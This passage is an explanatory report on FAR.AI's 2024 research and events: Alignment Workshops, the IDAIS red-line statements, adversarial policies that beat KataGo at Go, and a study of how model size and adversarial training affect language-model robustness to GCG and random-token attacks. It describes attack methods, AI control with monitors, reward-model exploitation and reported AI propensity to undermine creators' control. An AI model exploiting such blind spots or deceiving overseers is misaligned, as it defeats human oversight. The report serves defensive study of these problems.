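# FAR.AI in 2024: adversarial robustness research, workshops and international dialogues

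## FAR.AI, its workshops and the international dialogues

FAR.AI is a non-profit that researches AI safety and runs events for people in the field. It was founded in 2022, according to its press release *FAR.AI Launches Inaugural Technical Innovations for AI Policy Conference* (2025). Co-founder Adam Gleave was its chief executive in 2024. It also had a shared office, FAR.Labs, in Berkeley, California, where it hosted visiting researchers and held a seminar every Wednesday. FAR.AI's *2024 Year in Review* (2024), a newsletter and donation appeal, reports that the organisation produced 12 papers that year and that the office had more than 1,000 visitor-days.

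Most of the papers FAR.AI highlighted were about deliberate attacks on AI systems: programs that play the board game Go, language models of different sizes, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The exception was a study of how neural networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, learn to plan and whether their plans can be steered.

### Average performance and performance under attack

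A spam filter might sort 99 of every 100 ordinary messages correctly, but that figure is an average over whatever mail happens to arrive. A spammer can reword a message until a version gets through, then send that version a million times. He needs only one blind spot, which ordinary mail may hit only once in ten years. The filter's accuracy on ordinary mail is therefore a poor guide to how well it will stop him.

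The reworded message is an *adversarial attack*, an input or strategy chosen deliberately to make an AI system fail. *Adversarial robustness* is how well a system performs when someone is trying to make it fail. Researchers often measure it by the *attack success rate*, the share of previously correct cases that the model gets wrong under attack. The filter's owner can collect the spammer's messages and train the filter on them, which is *adversarial training*. The spammer can then study the new filter and write messages to get past it. This is an *adaptive attack*, one developed against the defended system, and a defence tested only against older attacks has not been seriously tested. Both sides use *compute*, the amount of calculation that goes into training, attacking or defending.

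Developers protect language models against misuse with *safeguards*, such as training a model to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. A *jailbreak* is an attack that makes the model comply anyway. Some developers also sell *fine-tuning*, further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, through an API (the interface by which a customer's software reaches the model). This exposes the model to *data poisoning*, in which harmful or corrupted examples in the training data, included deliberately or through poor curation, change its behaviour. An *open-weight model* has public parameters, so anyone can run or retrain it and the developer can't cut off access.

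### The Alignment Workshops

FAR.AI ran two Alignment Workshops in 2024. Its event page, *Vienna Alignment Workshop*, describes the series as a place for machine-learning researchers from industry, academia and government to debate alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The Vienna workshop took place on 21 July, just before ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and drew 129 people (Tan, 2024, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*). Nearly 100 people stayed the next day for an "unconference", an informal meeting with short talks and open sessions. The second workshop, in Santa Cruz on 24 and 25 October, drew 160 people (Tan, 2024, *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024*). Speakers came from Google DeepMind, the evaluation group METR and several universities, and one evening was devoted to a post-mortem on SB 1047, the AI safety bill that California's governor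 had vetoed a month earlier.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking other people's defences, gave the Vienna talk closest to FAR.AI's own research. He discussed a decade of work on adversarial attacks, which by Tan's summary had produced thousands of papers and little progress. He asked alignment researchers to learn from this by choosing their problems carefully and working out how to evaluate a solution before building one. His argument rests on one field's history, and alignment may turn out differently. But the failure he described is easy to repeat, because a defence can look good until someone competent attacks it.

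Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, went further, arguing that developers should design systems to be safe from the outset, with formal guarantees of the kind he associates with aviation and nuclear engineering. He compared adding safety to existing systems afterwards to trying to tame an alien technology. Formal guarantees require a specification, which is difficult to write for a general-purpose language model. An aircraft engineer can write down what counts as failure, but it is much less clear how anyone would do so for such a model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of formal verification (the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), was on the programme at Santa Cruz.

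Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, also at Santa Cruz, wanted to do without such guarantees. His approach, AI control, assumes that a model may have harmful goals and aims to limit the damage by using a trusted model to monitor the suspect one, checking for collusion between models, and running tests in which people play the adversary. He compared it to the way an organisation manages the risk from its own insiders. If that assumption is right, robustness matters more, because the attacker may be the model itself, and a monitor with a blind spot has the same problem as the spam filter. The speakers disagreed about how to achieve robustness. Alex Wei thought that letting models reason before they answer could help against jailbreaks, while Gleave questioned whether making models larger would make them robust.

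Tan wrote both reports for FAR.AI, which hosted the workshops, so their conclusion that the workshops strengthened the research community is not an independent one. The reports still give a fair idea of what people were arguing about. Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, told the Vienna audience that much of the debate on AI governance rested on precaution and speculation, and that progress would require clear concepts, solid evidence and agreement among experts. Chinese and Western scientists were already trying to produce some of that agreement in writing through a series of meetings.

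### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists, chiefly from China and the West, to discuss the risks of advanced AI and sign a joint statement. They are a form of track II diplomacy. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines this as informal and unofficial contact between private citizens. Four scientists convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford: Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

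FAR.AI's part in the series shrank over time. It organised and facilitated the first meeting with Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, as it reported in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had worked on that meeting, then founded the Safe AI Forum, which ran both 2024 dialogues. FAR.AI was the Forum's fiscal sponsor, an established charity that gives a new project a legal home until the project has its own charitable status. FAR.AI also gave the Forum's team strategic advice, and Gleave signed both statements. The local partners were the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, and, in Venice, the Berggruen Institute, a think tank.

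The Beijing dialogue took place on 10 and 11 March 2024. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed five limits:

- **Replication and improvement.** No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create others as capable, unless humans explicitly approve and assist.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
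- **Weapons.** No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other lines.

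The wording of the red lines matters for enforcement. The limits on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system can do, so a system could breach them without having harmed anyone, whereas the limit on power seeking concerns a system's actions. FAR.AI's own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), omits this distinction and describes a ban on developing systems that can do any of these things. The red lines also set no thresholds for words such as "unduly" and "substantially". The signatories knew the lines were not yet testable, and called for methods to make them so before there was a meaningful risk of a breach.

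For enforcement, they wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of compute or capability. Countries would lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules too weak. Developers would carry the burden of proof. Developers and government funders would each spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

On the second day, the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the start-up 01.AI. FAR.AI reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm".

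The Venice dialogue followed in early September. Its statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), is mostly about institutional arrangements. It calls on states to treat safety as an area for cooperation, apart from their competition over AI capabilities. One of its three proposals is for emergency preparedness agreements, under which each country's AI safety authority would commit to registering models, reporting incidents and drawing up contingency plans, as well as to "tripwires", warning signs agreed in advance. An international body would bring these authorities together.

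The second proposal, a safety assurance framework, builds directly on the Beijing red lines. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, capability levels at which a model might be approaching a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing, but for models above them, developers would have to submit a safety case before deployment. This would be a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check it, and monitoring would continue after release. This is a demanding standard, and the signatories themselves wrote that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model and that the science needed to control very advanced systems did not yet exist.

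The third proposal was therefore for independent research, paid for by global funds. Part of the money would go to verification, so that a state could check claims about AI made by a developer or another state without seeing secrets. Possible methods included audits, tamper-resistant software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. The Beijing demand for a third of research budgets had by now softened to "a significant fraction" of global spending.

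The lists of signatories give a better idea of who supported these texts than the press reports, which lead with the Turing Award winners. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported 24 signatories in Beijing, and IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 24 for Beijing and 31 for Venice. FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* adds McGurk to the Beijing list, and Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song of Berkeley to the Venice one. The newsletter included British government officials among the Beijing signatories, but nobody on the published list holds such a post.

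The signatories from Chinese industry in Beijing were Zhang Peng, head of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Nobody from OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic signed there. Sam Bowman of Anthropic was the only employee of a leading Western developer to sign in Venice. The political figures who signed were mostly retired, such as Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Geoffrey Hinton, the third Turing Award winner, signed both statements, though Tobin reported in a New York Times article, reprinted by Portside, that he took part in Venice only remotely.

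### The Forum's independence and the later dialogues

The Safe AI Forum is now an independent non-profit. On 1 May 2025, FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* that the handover was complete, and added that both sides had always meant the sponsorship to be temporary. Another FAR.AI page, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, dates the separation to the second half of 2024. The later date fits better, because FAR.AI's December 2024 newsletter still described the Forum as a sponsored project. Gleave joined the Forum's board in a personal capacity. FAR.AI continued to hold its own events, including a conference on AI policy in Washington in mid-2025 that brought together more than 150 people.

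The Forum held a fourth dialogue in Shanghai in July 2025, on deception by AI systems, and a fifth in London in April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the Forum and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative as the London hosts; FAR.AI is no longer among them.

Both later statements bear on the red lines set in Beijing in 2024. In Shanghai the signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control, which is close to what the red line on deception was meant to rule out. The London text, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces in full, goes further on cyberattacks. Its signatories said that frontier systems could now carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, and expected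 groups with minimal capacity to gain some state-level abilities within a year. Two years after Beijing, then, the scientists thought at least one red line was close to being crossed or already had been. They called the safeguards then in use "far from adequate" and were still asking for a means of enforcement, in this case testing before release under a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone.

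### Effects on policy

The best evidence that the dialogues influenced a government is circumstantial and comes from China. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2024) argued that senior scientists there often have more say in policy than their American counterparts, because academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies. He also laid out a suggestive sequence of events in 2024. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing statement in March, and in May Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges made at a summit in Seoul. In July the Communist Party's leadership called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in a major policy document.

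Sheehan did not claim that the dialogue caused either step, and his chronology gives reason to doubt that it did. A committee of China's science ministry had already asked in 2021 that AI remain under human control, and Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the idea in October 2023, shortly before the scientists first met at Ditchley. The committee's chair, Xue Lan, later signed the statements in Beijing and Venice. The statements may have recorded, and perhaps amplified, views already circulating in the Chinese system through the same people.

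Later sources can be read the same way. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control in a Chinese roadmap for technical standards. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Xi in July 2026 on the need to "forestall loss of control". It also lists Xue, Yao and Zeng Yi among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, founded in 2025. All three had signed both 2024 statements, though the memo does not mention IDAIS.

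Some observers doubt that the two sides mean the same thing by AI safety. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so an official call for it may refer to runaway systems or to politically sensitive content. China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media and political language, disagreed with Sheehan by name, arguing that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. This is a real problem for anyone who treats official phrases as evidence, but it applies less to the Beijing statement, which lists specific things a system must not do.

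Opinions of the statements have been mixed. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Nathan Gardels likened the Venice meeting to Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell's 1955 appeal against nuclear weapons, though he edits the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the meeting. Futurism found the Venice text strong on remedies but relatively vague about the risks. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended funding FAR.AI as the umbrella organisation for the dialogues. IAPS noted that such talks can also do harm if participants reveal how to build dangerous capabilities or what their own side can do.

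Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that such exchanges will matter to the extent that their findings reach policymaking. By that measure, the dialogues are hard to distinguish from other, similar ones. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, cited a count of 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, and reported that former negotiators and AI safety advocates expect very different things from them. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), on the think tank's own long-running talks with Tsinghua, makes a modest case for such talks as a place to test ideas before governments have settled their positions.

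The two governments have since moved towards official talks on AI. AI Safety in China reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the aim of the talks as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. This concern is also central to the London statement, but Bessent could easily have been worried about criminals with powerful hacking tools without it.

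## Defending Go programs against attack

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though human amateurs can beat the second program.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines, and compete to control more of the board. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking program, called the adversary, builds a small group and lets KataGo, the victim, surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it, which decides the game. KataGo could prevent this by capturing the small group in the middle, as a novice can easily learn to do. But it typically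 estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until the ring is almost lost, often until one move before the capture.

Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player who co-wrote the paper, learned this attack, known as the *cyclic attack*, from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

### How KataGo chooses moves

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses these to explore continuations, concentrating on the promising ones. The number of *visits* measures how much the program searches before each move.

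The 2022 network that Wang and colleagues attacked was already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits per move. More search helped it resist the attack, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting at which a single move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer.

KataGo learns by playing games against itself, training its network to predict the eventual winner and the moves that its search preferred, and repeating the process with the improved network. Wang and colleagues adapted this procedure to train the adversary, which played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it took its opponent's replies from KataGo's network, so an attacker must be able to query the network but doesn't need to see its parameters. Because an adversary that loses every game learns little,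 the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it improved.

The researchers' first adversary used a simpler trick, getting KataGo to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules used for computer Go. They blocked this with a hand-coded rule and trained again, which produced the cyclic attack.

### Why Go looked like a good place to start

Nobody had designed KataGo to resist attack, so a simple countermeasure might have been enough to protect it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three such countermeasures.

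The researchers had good reasons to expect that they could defend Go programs. Go programs are much further above human level than language models or image classifiers, and the rules limit an attacker to legal moves. Go is also a contest, so playing well and resisting attack should not conflict. The researchers also had a clear first attack to defend against, one that people can understand and teach each other to stop.

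The researchers wanted a Go program that would not make game-losing blunders a human would avoid, and that an adversary trained with little compute could not reliably beat. In their standard tests, the adversary used 600 visits per move, while the victim's number of visits varied.

### Training on hand-written positions

David Wu, KataGo's lead developer, had begun the first defence in December 2022. He started a small share of KataGo's self-play games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. This mild form of adversarial training stopped the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the patched KataGo, and the retrained adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

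Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise on networks that had received several times as much of this training. A new cyclic adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network when that network used 4,096 visits, and 27% when it used 65,536. They estimate that this network needs only 64 visits to be superhuman.

They also trained an adversary from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, hoping it would find a different one. It found the *gift attack*, which won 91% of games against the same network at 512 visits. The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids recreating an earlier board position. The adversary arranges the stones so that KataGo makes a pointless move that gives up two stones. After the adversary captures them, KataGo needs to take one stone back but can't, because that would recreate an earlier position. This gives the adversary time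 to rescue a group that had been almost certain to be captured.

KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that superko forbids, but Wu found that its predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. His best guess is that the network had overgeneralised from ordinary games, where similar shapes are harmless. The trap is only two or three moves deep. A longer search usually finds it, and the attack's win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits.

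In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May the cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary's from 91% to zero at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which gets KataGo to build a larger, oblong ring. The new adversary won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

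This took 293 GPU-days of further training (a GPU-day is one graphics processor, here an Nvidia V100, running for one day). Including the earlier training it built on, the adversary's training totaled 9% of the victim's. Pelrine copied the new attack by hand and, on his third attempt, beat the December network at 4,096 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu had to keep KataGo strong for ordinary players, so positions from attacks remained a tiny part of its training. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some strength. They trained the 2022 network against the original adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved network, and continued this way for nine rounds. In each round the network played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

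With 256 visits, each new network quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, and it could still beat the earlier ones. But the last adversary, which trained against the final network using 26% as much compute as that network's own training, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine adversaries relied on rings that differed mainly in location, size and the shape of the group inside, so a person who can stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop them all.

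The researchers also tested attackers that were not in the earlier rounds. One won 81% of games at 512 visits with 5% of the victim's compute, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. It gets KataGo to build a ring that includes "bamboo joints", normally a safe way to connect stones, and then threatens to cut one of them. KataGo protects the joint and loses the whole ring. Another new attacker, which begins by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

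The steep drop at higher visits might mean that the final network had become much more robust, or that these two training runs had settled on poor strategies. The last adversary of the nine rounds also never trained against a victim with more than 512 visits, yet it still won often at 65,536. Progress in such runs is hard to predict. The original adversary barely improved for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

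The training used to defend the network also weakened its play somewhat, although playing well and resisting attack may not conflict in principle in Go. At 4,096 visits, the final network lost 66% of its games to the 2022 network it had started from, but it was still clearly superhuman.

### Replacing the convolutional network

The third defence replaced the convolutional network, which KataGo and the other leading Go programs use, with a vision transformer, an architecture developed for images. A convolutional network processes small neighbourhoods of the board and combines the results layer by layer. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails when the group is large. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might not make the same mistake if Wu was right.

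Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer by self-play for 563 GPU-days. They call the program superhuman in a blog post, *Beyond the Board* (2024), but in the paper they estimate that it plays at the level of top professionals, just short of superhuman, with 32,768 visits and passes the highest human rating on record only at 65,536. The project's page *Vision transformer* reports three games against professionals. The program won two and lost the other after mishandling a notoriously difficult opening.

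A cyclic adversary trained against the new program beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits. That rate is low, but a top-level program should never lose to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

The researchers isolated the mistake in a small test on an 11-by-11 board, with a position that contained a ring and was winning for Black. At 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 80%. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell below 2%. At 2,048 visits, the transformer also evaluated the original position correctly.

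Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, though they allow that a much deeper transformer might avoid it. Self-play, which all these programs have in common, became the main suspected cause. A program that plays only itself always faces an opponent with the same weaknesses. If neither side can attack a ring effectively, rings rarely decide games, so training doesn't correct how the network evaluates them. Wu later gave a similar explanation, that fights over rings come in an enormous number of variants, self-play produces few of them, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over.

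The transformer experiment did not test this explanation, because the transformer also learned by self-play. Some indirect evidence comes from a Taiwanese paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which proposed ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. To save compute, the researchers trained their full-size Go networks on a million games between strong human players. They then played each network against the original cyclic adversary 720 times, from openings that already contained a circular pattern. A purely convolutional network lost 70% of these games and ResTNet lost 24%.

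Neither network had learned from self-play, yet both lost to the attack, so self-play is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A shortage of rings in the training games, whoever played them, would fit both sets of results. The gap between the two networks also suggests that Wu's first idea was partly right, and that convolutions make the problem worse but aren't necessary for it.

ResTNet did well against a fixed adversary, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new one against their network, which would have been a harder test. KataGo's patched networks also did well against old adversaries, then lost to new ones.

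In May 2024, the KataGo project began releasing stronger networks with a larger architecture. Tseng and colleagues did not test these networks because attacking them would have required extra engineering. There are no known tests of them from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether a newly trained adversary could still beat KataGo.

### The cost of attack and defence

All three defences failed against new attacks, but the researchers report one "positive signal" on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used to train the victim.

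That ratio overstates the defender's advantage. A defender who wants to train against an attack before anyone uses it has to find the attack first, which means spending resources on both the search and the training. The search for attacks limited the number of rounds the researchers could run.

The defences also increased the compute needed for new attacks, as Tseng and colleagues say in the blog post, but mainly against victims that search a lot. At 256 visits, the bamboo-joint adversary was winning more than 60% of games against the final network after about 500 GPU-days. The original adversary had needed longer to beat the undefended KataGo. At 1,024 visits and above, the defended network was clearly harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues still think the offence-defence balance in Go favours attackers, meaning that they gain more from additional compute than defenders do.

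Their set-up favours the attacker in one way, since the adversary can play any number of games against a frozen victim. They suggest that a defender could instead keep updating the program as attacks arrive, train it against a varied population of opponents, and find more efficient ways to generate attacks. In the version published at the AAAI conference, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) add that victims need to generalise better from the attacks they have seen. Poor generalisation looks like the main problem, because KataGo trained on many kinds of ring and still lost to a new one.

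### What Go implies for alignment

Tseng and colleagues argue that if strongly superhuman programs can't be made robust in a game with fixed rules, robustness in open-ended uses will probably be harder still. Wang and colleagues had been more cautious, allowing that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. KataGo still had the weakness in May 2024, after nearly a year and a half of further training. Some readers of the 2023 result had seen the weakness as a curiosity and expected such training to remove it.

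Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that learns from human ratings to score the first one's answers. If the reward model has a blind spot like KataGo's, the language model may learn to exploit it to get high scores for bad answers. FAR.AI's Go researchers argue that many proposals for aligning more capable systems have this weakness because they also rely on a helper AI for feedback.

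Critics reply that the process largely corrects itself, because when the language model finds a way to fool the judge, people can rate the bad answers and retrain the judge. On this view, a fragile judge only means that developers need more human ratings, and they already have commercial reasons to reduce that need.

Gleave mostly accepts this for ordinary training on human ratings, where he thinks the worst outcome is probably a useless model rather than a dangerous one. But he thinks the number of ratings needed could grow much faster than the critics assume, and that people can't provide corrections at all on tasks too complex for them to judge.

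The Go experiments partly support both sides. Fixing a known exploit took few resources, as the critics would expect. But the fixes generalised so badly that a slightly different ring required a new fix, which supports Gleave's worry about the resources defence requires. His point about complex tasks is harder to test in Go, because every game ends with a score and the researchers always knew when KataGo had been fooled. If an AI were judging work that people couldn't check, they might never discover that it needed fixing.

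## Whether larger language models are harder to attack

Language models have improved largely because developers made them bigger and trained them on more text. If size also made them harder to attack, much of the robustness problem might go away without special effort. Larger image classifiers tend to resist attacks better than small ones, though robustness improves slowly with size. But KataGo was vulnerable to attack despite playing Go at a superhuman level.

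A team led by Nikolaus Howe at FAR.AI published several versions of a study on this question. Early results appeared in July 2024 in *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues) and a blog post, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* A longer version, *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*, followed later that year, and the final paper, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025), appeared at ICML. Some conclusions changed between versions, and one reversed.

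### Why the researchers used classifiers

For most experiments, the researchers turned language models into classifiers, such as spam filters, because a classifier's label is either right or wrong. With a chatbot, people may disagree about whether an answer to a dangerous question is useful enough to count as a success for the attacker. To make the classifiers, the researchers replaced each model's final layer, which normally predicts the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), with one that chooses between two labels, and then fine-tuned the model on each task.

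Suppose a filter labels 190 of 200 messages correctly. An attacker modifies those 190, and the filter now gets 57 of them wrong. The attack success rate is 57/190, or 30%. The ten messages the filter originally got wrong don't count, so mistakes it makes without an attack don't raise the rate.

Most of the models came from Pythia, a family of open-weight models that were trained on the same text with the same procedure and differ mainly in size. As classifiers, they had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The 2025 paper added models with up to 14 billion parameters from Qwen2.5, a newer Alibaba family.

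The models had to recognise spam, judge whether a film review was positive, and pick the more helpful or the less harmful of two chatbot conversations. Two further tasks, checking whether two passwords matched and deciding which of two words was longer, were artificial.

The main attacks added ten tokens to the end of the text and left the rest unchanged, so a spam message was still spam. One attack tried random tokens until the model's label changed or the budget ran out. The other, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), used the model's parameters to find promising replacements, kept the best one and repeated this many times.

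### Size without adversarial training

On film reviews, larger models were much harder to attack. GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. In the word-length task, size made no difference.

Even the favourable results depend on how long the attacker keeps trying. Howe and colleagues had to choose a suitable attack strength for each task, because with enough iterations the success rate approached 100%. Accuracy on ordinary data also didn't indicate how hard a model was to attack. In the July 2024 experiments, the smallest model labelled 98.5% of ordinary emails correctly and the largest 99%.

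Much of the variation in robustness was due to chance. The team took copies of the same model saved at slightly different points late in pretraining (the initial training on general text) and fine-tuned each. The differences between these copies could outweigh the effect of doubling the model's size, and sometimes of increasing it tenfold. In the blog post, Howe and colleagues suggest that training can settle on many solutions that work equally well on ordinary data, only some of which hold up under attack. Pythia's developers trained each size only once, so a difference between two sizes may partly reflect chance differences between their training runs.

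The results were much more regular when the researchers varied the attacker's compute. Each tenfold increase multiplied the odds of success by roughly the same factor. If that factor were three, for instance, a success rate of 10% (odds of one to nine) would rise to 25% after one tenfold increase and 50% after two. Larger models had an advantage on most tasks. Attackers had to use compute equal to a larger share of the model's pretraining compute to reach a given success rate, and gained less from each further doubling.

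### Examples and compute in adversarial training

In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked some of the training examples and added the results, with their correct labels, to a pool. They then trained the model on a mixture of attacked and clean examples. In the later versions, they also strengthened the attack from round to round, because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped causing mistakes.

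Within five rounds of adversarial training, attack success on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or rose, whereas the defended Go network had become a weaker player. Adversarial training also took much less compute to improve robustness than building a larger model did. In the late 2024 version, adversarial training with less than 2% of pretraining compute cut the attack success rate from 95% to 2%. Making the model larger cut it from 99% to 15% on film reviews, the task where size helped most.

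Larger models were more *sample efficient*, meaning they needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took more computation, so they were less *compute efficient* than small models, which could reach the same level with less computation overall.

In July 2024, Howe and colleagues gave an example using models of 17.6 million and 44.7 million parameters. The smaller model trained for eight rounds, or 2,900 batches of examples, and the larger for four, or 1,250 batches. Multiplying batches by parameters gives about 51 billion parameter updates for the smaller model and 56 billion for the larger. The smaller model took slightly less compute to train and ended up more robust.

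Larger models make better use of each example of an attack, which matters when examples are scarce, as when a developer pays people to find jailbreaks. When a program can generate as many examples as the developer wants, compute is the limit, so compute efficiency matters more.

In July 2024 the researchers concluded that larger models respond "substantially better" to adversarial training and level off at higher robustness, though they noted that small models might catch up if they received as much compute. By 2025 they had weakened the claim, reporting that models of different sizes improved at similar rates and that larger ones kept any initial lead but did not extend it.

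### Defending against unfamiliar attacks

Defences in Go generalised poorly to new attacks, but those in language models generalised somewhat better. Models trained against GCG resisted a version of it with twice as many iterations, whatever their size. They also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that finds its tokens by a different method.

The models had more trouble when the attack tokens were moved. When the researchers inserted the tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model resisted reliably, although a person who had learned to ignore gibberish at the end of a text would presumably ignore it there too. The researchers ran this compute-intensive test only once.

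The July 2024 and 2025 versions of the paper report opposite results for models trained against random tokens and then attacked with GCG. In the 2024 version, larger models benefited more from the training. Attack success fell below 25% after four rounds for models above 100 million parameters, but was still near 70% after ten rounds for smaller models. In the 2025 version, smaller models benefited more, with attack success against them falling from above 95% to below 75%.

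Howe and colleagues also reversed their explanation. In the 2024 blog post, they thought that large models might have learned an abstract rule that small models couldn't learn, such as ignoring strange tokens at the end. In 2025 they suspected that such a rule was simple enough to help small models, while large ones needed training against more sophisticated attacks. They tested neither explanation directly.

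The set-up had changed in several ways:

| | July 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model given adversarial training | 909 million parameters | 11.6 billion parameters |
| Clean training examples | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Rounds of training on random tokens | 10 for every size | 5 for the largest models, up to 250 for the smallest |
| Random attempts per example in training | up to 1,280 | 1,024, rising to 2,048 |
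| GCG iterations in the test | 10 | 128 |

The test attack in 2025 ran almost 13 times as long, so a defence that was good enough in July 2024 might have failed against it. The smallest models also had many more rounds to improve. The choice of measure may also explain part of the reversal, because the researchers first emphasised how robust the models became and later how much their robustness had improved. In the late 2024 version, larger models still ended up more robust after this training, probably in large part because they started out more robust.

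The papers don't separate these possible causes. But the later results give little support to the July 2024 suggestion that robustness to weak attacks starts to carry over to strong ones once a model passes 100 million parameters.

### The offence-defence balance

More compute helps both attackers and defenders, so the researchers also compared how much each side gains from it. A graph in the 2025 paper plots the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on a single input against the compute used for adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples.

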